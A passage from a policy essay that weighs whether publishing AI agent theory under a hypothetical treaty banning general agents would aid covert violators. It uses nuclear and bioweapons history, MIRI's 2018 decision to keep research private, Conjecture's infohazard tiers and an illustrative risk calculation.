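Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, thought Dobson and Selden's confidence in even the simpler design was unwarranted. The laboratory's own calculations, which used computer programs that Dobson and Selden did not have, disagreed with theirs. The historian Alex Wellerstein sees no sign in the summary report that anyone else expected the design to work as planned. Officials have blacked out much of that report, and nobody built the bomb, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have worked.

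The experiment also covered only the design, so Dobson and Selden did not have to obtain nuclear material, run a factory or hide from inspectors. They estimated that just one of the plants a country needed would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, at 1960s prices. Even if they succeeded completely, they showed only that open literature could take a small team through the cheapest part of the project.

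The government classified the design as top secret although it came entirely from open sources, much as the "born secret" rule would suggest. The National Security Archive found that when officials released part of the report in 1995, they removed even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. Readers could have learned from the list which publications mattered, just as they could learn from a public ban under the draft AI treaty that a particular theorem matters.

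### Iraq and a method that America had abandoned

Iraq had promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Iraqi scientists settled on a uranium weapon, and Saddam Hussein had them pursue several enrichment methods at once, according to USC Dornsife.

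One of the methods Iraq's physicists took up was American and dated from the Second World War. The United States abandoned it in 1947 and declassified it in 1949, according to Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?*. Later bomb-makers looked down on it, but the Iraqis had good reason to use it because almost everything about it was in print.

Hanley (2003), in *Atoms for Peace by US gave nuclear key to Iraq*, draws on the account of Imad Khadduri, who coordinated scientific documents for Iraq's nuclear weapons programme from 1987. Khadduri learned from a library index that Iraq had received some 30 books and reports on the wartime American bomb project. They were part of a 1956 gift under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's scheme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. He found them in a locked attic after days of searching. The literature also referred to 164 patents, and Iraqi students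 in Geneva collected copies from the international patent office there. Khadduri says that within four months the engineers had plenty of information they could apply at once.

Khadduri told this story in a self-published memoir, and because his job was finding documents, he may overrate what they achieved. Still, his account is good evidence that a covert programme will go to great trouble to collect published work, including work its publishers regard as obsolete.

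The project was expensive even with the documents. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the programme's equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 were worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. These figures cover the whole programme, not just the American method.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered the enrichment work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them in. Other governments had studied overhead images and directed the inspectors to an army barracks. Photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show Iraqi authorities refusing to admit a team led by Kay in June 1991. The head of the IAEA then flew to Iraq with a high-level mission, and Iraq promised full access. On 7 July, Iraq declared its enrichment work but still denied that it wanted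 a weapon. Its foreign minister claimed that Iraq had "constantly observed" its obligations.

In the same declaration, Iraq said it had used the American method to produce only half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. That enrichment level is about the same as in power station fuel and far too low for a bomb. Davis and Kay nevertheless judged that Iraq's factory had put it only 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Both figures could be right, since the first is for what Iraq had already made and the second is a projection of what it could have made.

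Iraq's experience supports the claim that covert violators prize published knowledge, but that knowledge was unlike agent theory. Khadduri collected detailed equipment designs for a method that American engineers had already used on an industrial scale. The closest equivalent in AI would be a complete training recipe with working code.

Iraq also made the opposite trade from the one in the argument about AI. It accepted a wasteful method, which Khadduri says used huge amounts of electricity, and made up for the waste with money, power and labour. A violator with sixteen chips could not choose a method that wastes computing merely because it was well documented.

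### The Soviet Union's hidden laboratories

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which the treaty prohibits. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Four scholars reviewed the book in a 2016 forum (Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*).

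*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, describes how the Soviet Union staffed Vector, a new facility. Its managers recruited excellent virologists from the university in nearby Novosibirsk to work under a famous smallpox expert. The recruits knew the scientific literature of their field but still spent about five years learning weapons work, even with specialists from another facility training them. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

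Secrecy made all this harder. In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which preceded the book, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that clandestine programmes restrict how knowledge spreads among their own staff. The Soviet authorities also built facilities far apart, and a climate of suspicion led to arrests and dismissals. Some scientists falsified their results. A covert AI laboratory might gain less from a published idea than an open laboratory would, because fewer of its staff could discuss it.

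Yet the Soviet programme was not a failure by its own standards of output. It produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to Eden, who cites press reports of a defector's warnings. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes what progress it made largely to the country's long history of research in the relevant sciences. That history gave it what she calls absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge.

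Her explanation doesn't cover how much Biopreparat took from Western journals, so the Soviet case is better evidence about the role of skill than about the role of published research. But it does suggest that a country with strong laboratories of its own could have used a Western paper far more easily than Iraq, where the regime replaced experienced biologists with party loyalists. If the same holds in AI, a published theorem would help a state with a strong research tradition much more than it would help a small group of amateurs.

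### What the documents left out

Open literature leaves out what scholars call tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can't get from written descriptions. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argues that such knowledge plays a vital part in making nuclear weapons, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in a sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted it back would have to go through something like the original invention again.

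The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes two countries' attempts to copy the American bomb using far better information than any library could offer. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but copying the bomb still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain took even longer, despite having help from scientists who had worked on the original.

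These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because designing a bomb was only part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the nuclear material took an enormous effort in a country the war had devastated. Even perfect instructions would not have removed the delay this caused.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar gaps in biology between documents and results. One controversial influenza experiment took ten years of preparation and four of research, but the resulting article was eight pages long. Even the original makers of a product can lose the skill to make it. In the early 2000s, after many specialists had retired, the US government had trouble reproducing a material for its Trident warheads. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, equipment and written recipes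 were not enough without the staff's accumulated experience.

The roundtable's reviewers admired this work but doubted that the barriers are as dependable as it suggests. Jacques Hymans complained that the book never clearly defines success. The Soviet Union struggled for years to make weapons that satisfied its army, yet an accidental anthrax leak in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an agent alone is not a weapon. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves out agents that could still kill many people.

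Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, also asked how such a badly run programme had produced anything at all. Hymans suggested that its size might have protected scientists from interference by Moscow. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nothing in their research rules out someone putting together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, and they say South Africa did this to some extent.

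The practical skill needed to build a forbidden AI agent also depends on the violator's standards. Making one as reliable as a commercial product will take a great deal of skill. But if the violator would accept an agent that often fails and sometimes does something very dangerous, the historical record of slow and disappointing programmes is less reassuring.

### Which ingredient was scarce

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that anyone who wants nuclear weapons must get the material and learn to use it. Biological materials have too many peaceful uses for governments to restrict them in the same way, so knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons. A ban on general agents would resemble the nuclear case, since inspectors would monitor the chips but could do little about ideas.

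Knowledge can partly replace chips, as the transformer showed, but another decade of reading by Dobson and Selden would not have removed the need for a $60 million plant. A covert AI developer would therefore probably value a good idea more than nuclear history suggests.

It also understates the alternatives to having one. Iraq could not download enriched uranium, but a violator that finds a good enough open-weight model has no reason to search old reports.

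### Whether software carries the missing skill

Nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs had not eliminated the need for human judgement in their work. These programs are a natural place to look for designers' skill in written form, and at the time of the interviews an American one could run to a million lines of code.

Copying AI software provides more than copying weapons design software, because a trained model is already a working AI system, while a bomb designed with software still has to be built. Whoever runs the model benefits from the skill that went into training it without having to acquire that skill.

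Skilled AI teams also seem able to make good use of each other's published research. DeepSeek, for example, took most of the innovations behind V3 from other groups' publications. A reader who has the code for a method can run it and compare the results with the published ones. By contrast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes biologists who judge by eye whether their cells look "happy", and experiments that depend on humidity, air circulation and other conditions that nobody recorded. Computing depends much less on such conditions. Still, DeepSeek had thousands of chips and an experienced staff, so it was well equipped to use what others had published.

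AI models could also provide some of the skill that used to require a teacher. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies managed the engineering but not the research as a whole, and the weapons designers similarly distinguished what their computer programs could do from what still took judgement. If that division lasts, a violator could get help with code from a model but would still be short of people who can tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

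None of this is much evidence that covert violators would prize an untested theorem about ideal agents, which is more like the nuclear physics in textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect that knowledge to survive even if every weapons designer retires, but they do not think it would be enough to rebuild the bomb.

### How many people it takes

The number of people a project needs affects how hard the project is to hide and how much it depends on skills that aren't recorded in documents.

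| Project | People |
|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment, design only | 2 at a time |
| Los Alamos, wartime bomb design | Several thousand |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1981–1991 | About 27,000 |
| Fully experienced US bomb designers in 1995 | A few dozen at most |
| Staff critical to frontier AI in 2025, as Scher and colleagues estimate | Hundreds |
| Tiny Recursive Model, a narrow puzzle solver | 1 |

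Weapons programmes need enormous numbers of staff for industrial production. A covert AI project that already had its chips would not need this and would look more like a design team. Iraq concealed much of a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff until it lost a war, so inspectors could find a few dozen programmers very hard to notice, even if the agencies that Scher and colleagues propose were tracking researchers.

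Recruiting would be easier too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites 1990s research finding that it takes five to ten years to retrain a civilian physicist as a weapons physicist. An engineer who builds commercial agents today would need almost no retraining to build illegal ones.

A long ban might change this. If 5 per cent of the people with hands-on experience of building general agents left the field each year and nobody replaced them, only 36 per cent would remain after twenty years. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts such a loss of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make nuclear disarmament hard to reverse. As skills faded, old papers would become less useful to a violator, because fewer people could use them to build a working system.

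The loss would probably be slower in AI than in weapons design, because companies would still build narrow systems and tools, and engineers would keep practising many of the same skills. The nuclear equivalent would be a disarmed world that still employed thousands of people to build devices similar to bombs.

### Copying and inventing

Iraq, the Soviet bomb project and the Nth Country physicists all knew that a bomb was possible, because the United States had already built one. A violator trying to build an agent more capable than any existing system would lack that advantage, so we can learn little from these cases about how much a purely conceptual insight would help.

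The original Manhattan Project is a better comparison. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, its physicists first expected the difficulty to be producing the fissile material, not making a bomb from it. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Theory had pointed to an achievable goal but given experts a poor idea of the work needed to reach it.

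If agent theory is equally incomplete, a violator might even waste time on it. Montgomery suggests letting would-be proliferators pursue weapons that will not work. He recalls that American officials let Iran import lasers in the late 1970s, knowing that it was investigating them for uranium enrichment, because they had concluded that the technology was unworkable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

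Iraq's use of an abandoned American method lends her objection some support. The United States had run that method on an industrial scale and knew its faults thoroughly before releasing the reports, yet a secret weapons programme still used them three decades later. Nobody understands the practical uses of agent theory nearly as well, so a researcher who publishes a theorem because it seems useless to builders is making a much less informed guess.

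## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its research private

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Its researchers had produced much of the theory about agents that reason about and modify themselves, and they feared that some of their next results might help people build more capable AI. There was no ban on general agents at the time, so they were worried about ordinary AI research rather than covert violators. But a theorist working under a ban would have to weigh much the same things.

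### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update*, which he wrote with help from several colleagues. MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular safety benefit. It called such research "nondisclosed-by-default".

MIRI's aim was what Soares called deconfusion, which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. He did not know whether this would help people build AI. MIRI's theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each result, so the user knows how large the error can be, but doesn't make any computation faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. But the theory might instead resemble probability theory,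 which cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it very difficult to predict which of the two a new insight would resemble, so he concluded that MIRI should be conservative and accept "potentially very long delays" before releasing anything.

Soares also thought the danger depended on how much time was left. If deep learning was already close to general AI, new theory would come too late to influence it. The risk was greater if people had many years to turn the concepts into more capable systems. A ban that lasted decades would give them those years, so by his reasoning it would make theory more dangerous even if violators had plenty of chips.

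Another reason was that some researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole lines of thought because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, participants reported thinking more freely. The new policy let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers later, before anyone outside heard of it. The only evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports.

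Soares also believed that outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, MIRI's theory of probabilities for unproved mathematical claims, and explaining half-finished ideas took time. This is in tension with the fear of helping builders, because a theory that practitioners ignore can't help them much. Soares could hold both views because he expected the theory to become useful only once it was mature, but then the main reason to keep early results private is to save time.

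### What became of the private work

MIRI continued to publish some theory after deciding to keep its research private. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy alongside new posts on decision theory and on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) listed a good deal of public theory, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. In the Cartesian frames framework, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to describe the situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a way of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the agent can consider. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) highlighted a paper by Andrew Critch that generalises Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. A covert violator could therefore have read plenty of new agent theory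 while the policy was in force.

MIRI kept the work it was most excited about private, and Soares described it only in outline in 2018. The researchers wanted new foundations for optimization that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training a neural network by making many small corrections to its parameters. MIRI's treaty drafters later worried about this kind of departure from deep learning. But Soares wrote that the new methods did not have to be more computationally efficient than existing ones, and a violator with few chips would need methods that were. He also wrote that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, in which an agent has to trust its successors, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

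By the end of 2020, the project had "largely failed", in Soares's words. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research.

Soares did not name secrecy as a cause, and nobody can rerun the project in public to check whether it was one. Still, in 2018 he had expected the policy to speed up research considerably, and in 2020 he gave the slow pace of the work as part of the reason for giving up. If the researchers made mistakes in the theory or in how they pursued it, outside readers might have noticed some of them sooner.

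MIRI then moved away from this kind of research. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had made policy and public communication its main priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and gained some hope that governments might act. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". By December 2025, MIRI (2025) had a communications team and a governance team, and still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research.

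The strategy update gives another reason to doubt how much the secrecy had protected anyone. After GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some people at MIRI found it more plausible that developers could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further algorithmic advances. If so, withholding theory does little in an open race, because developers don't need it. Withholding it could do more under the treaty MIRI now proposes, which would ban the large training runs that make theory unnecessary.

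### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Four years after MIRI's decision, the AI safety start-up Conjecture published more detailed rules for handling information that could speed up the development of general AI. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) assigns each project one of three labels.

| Level | Who may know | How it can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator agree |
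| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

The coordinator knows about every secret project. Any technical or conceptual project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" starts out secret, so the policy covers theory as well as code.

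Conjecture limited who knew each secret because the more people know a secret, the less likely it is to be kept. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. Even if each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance is only about 74 per cent. This calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why a company can't rely on telling everyone and asking them to be discreet.

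Employees also had to hide any interest in using certain published methods, because showing it could draw other people's attention to those methods. The US government followed the same logic when it blacked out the reading list of the Nth Country physicists.

### The case against silence

Soares acknowledged substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from outsiders, find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and no longer speed up other people's work by sharing results as they came. He also expected trouble raising money, since donors could see less of what they were paying for. Any such trouble is hard to detect in the accounts. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, and it had enough support in 2020 and 2021 that it held no fundraiser until 2025.

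The damage to other researchers may have been worse. A critic argues in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* that in some areas nobody outside MIRI knows what it tried or why it failed. Other researchers can't check its conclusions or learn from its mistakes, so they must either repeat the mistakes or take MIRI's word. The critic calls the secrecy understandable, but says general reflections on strategy are a poor substitute for an account of a failed approach.

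Secrecy also makes claims impossible to verify, because outsiders cannot distinguish an institute with dangerous insights from one with none. MIRI deserves credit for announcing its failure in 2020, but readers still had to trust its judgement that the results had been worth hiding until then.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that an organisation can publish next year what it withholds today, but once it has released a result, in the words of Conjecture's policy, "we cannot take it back". This is a strong argument for a short delay when the danger is unclear. It gets weaker as the delay grows, because others lose years in which they could have built on the result. Soares made this point himself and added that somebody else may repeat the work during a long wait.

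### The danger of one paper

These arguments are easier to compare with numbers. The marginal danger of a theory paper can be written as

D = p × s × q

where p is the chance that someone building a dangerous agent exists, reads the paper and can use it, s is the time it saves that builder, and q is the chance that the builder would not soon have had the idea anyway. D is the average time by which the paper brings a dangerous agent closer. All the numbers below are invented.

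| Factor | Without a ban | Under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| p: a builder exists, reads it and can use it | 50% | 5% |
| s: time saved | 1 month | 12 months |
| q: the idea would not have come soon anyway | 10% | 60% |
| D: average time saved | 0.05 months (1.5 days) | 0.36 months (11 days) |

The ban cuts p because companies can no longer use the paper openly. The 5 per cent could be the product of a one-in-four chance that a covert violator exists and a one-in-five chance that it finds and understands the paper.

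Monitoring increases s, because a violator with few chips has to test designs one after another. If it had twenty to try, a paper that ruled out half of them could save it a year or more, whereas a company able to test all twenty at once would save money but little time. The ban also raises q by slowing independent discovery.

In this example the ban makes the paper about seven times more dangerous, although it cuts the chance of a dangerous reader by a factor of ten. But if s, the time the paper saved the violator, were less than about seven weeks, the paper would be less dangerous under the ban than without one, and an untested theorem might well save less time than that. Capable AI models could also lower q. If the violator's own models would probably find the idea soon, so that q was 10 per cent, as it is without a ban, D would drop to 0.06 months, almost the same as without a ban.

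The danger from a paper depends on how many readers would misuse it, and that number could fall under a ban even as their share of the readership rose. Suppose a paper has 1,000 readers today, 100 of whom would use it to build dangerous agents, and only 20 readers under a ban, four of them violators. The share of dangerous readers has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but their number has fallen from 100 to four. The share is still relevant because, as it rises, there are fewer well-meaning readers to benefit from the paper for each reader who might misuse it.

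A researcher might also need the second column today. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide to writing on dangerous information, mainly in biology, has a category for information that is harmless now but becomes dangerous after later advances. A new law could similarly make a theory paper more dangerous. If there is a one-in-five chance of a ban, publishing now adds 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.07 months of later danger, more than the 0.05 months from today's builders.

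Saving time also matters more to someone in hiding. Suppose a covert project needs five years, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year. Its chance of finishing undetected is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. A paper that saves it a year raises this to 41 per cent. Using the table's values of p and q, the paper adds 0.05 × 0.6 × 8, or about 0.24 percentage points, to the chance that a violator succeeds.

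### What overseers and safety researchers gain

A published result also reaches the people enforcing the ban. If a new theory cut the computing power needed for a dangerous agent to a seventh, inspectors could lower the limit on unmonitored chips from sixteen to two. They could also learn what to look for in a suspicious program's code.

This is a good reason to tell overseers, but a researcher could send them the result in confidence rather than publish it. The case for publishing is stronger when overseers can't judge the theory themselves and need many independent mathematicians to check it.

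The larger benefit is that theory might solve the safety problem that has to be solved before the ban can end. Every year of the ban gives violators another chance, so ending it sooner reduces the danger. Suppose a violator has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in each year, and the paper has a one-in-ten chance of letting governments end the ban safely two years early. The paper then removes 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.24 it adds. If the paper's chance is only one in a hundred, it removes 0.04 points, and the researcher should keep it private.

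One in ten is a very generous estimate for a single paper, given how MIRI judged its own progress. A saving of twelve months is also generous, and the two estimates are linked, because someone who doubts that a theorem about ideal agents applies to real systems should expect it to help neither side much. The link is weak mainly for theory like interval arithmetic, which makes a system safer without making it cheaper or more capable. Such work is the easiest to justify publishing under a ban.

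### Review, restricted circulation and delay

Both MIRI and Conjecture saw options between publishing and permanent silence. MIRI had reviewed some work for danger before the 2018 policy. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled in Soares's post that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was harmless before releasing it. But a reviewer has to predict what others will build, and Soares warned that it may be hard to know what ideas will follow five or ten years later. Conjecture's requirement that outsiders approve a release at least guards against researchers who want to publish their own discoveries, or who overrate how dangerous those discoveries are.

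Sharing a result with a few people would let them check it without making it public. Soares suggested sharing some findings with other closed safety groups, and the critic of MIRI's secrecy proposed a large, private annual conference. Smaller groups are more likely to keep a secret. Conjecture calculated that if each person is 95 per cent likely to keep it, the chance that everyone does is 77 per cent for five people and 21 per cent for thirty.

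Biosecurity researchers have faced similar choices. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* proposes a written manual on which information is hazardous and a hotline for newcomers who are unsure. Under strict secrecy, people can stop discussing harmless subjects because nobody has told them where the limits are, and both proposals address this problem. A theorist working alone under a ban would need such advice even more, since a wrong guess could break the law.

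Delaying publication could work better under a ban than it does now, because a withheld result would probably stay unknown for longer. Overseers could use that time to change their limits, much as software companies fix a security flaw before the person who found it publishes the details. The delay should last as long as the overseers need, rather than a fixed number of years.

Researchers could also publish results but withhold the means of producing more. OpenAI did this, whatever its reasons, with its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Readers could check the proofs but couldn't use the unreleased model on their own problems. Similarly, a theorist could publish a proof but withhold the code and experiments that turn it into a working system.

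Researchers could also publish only their failures, as MIRI's critic wanted. This would spare safety researchers some wasted effort and seems safer than publishing successes, but it could still help someone violating a ban. In the example with twenty possible designs, a report that ten had failed would save a violator as much time as a theorem that ruled out the same ten.
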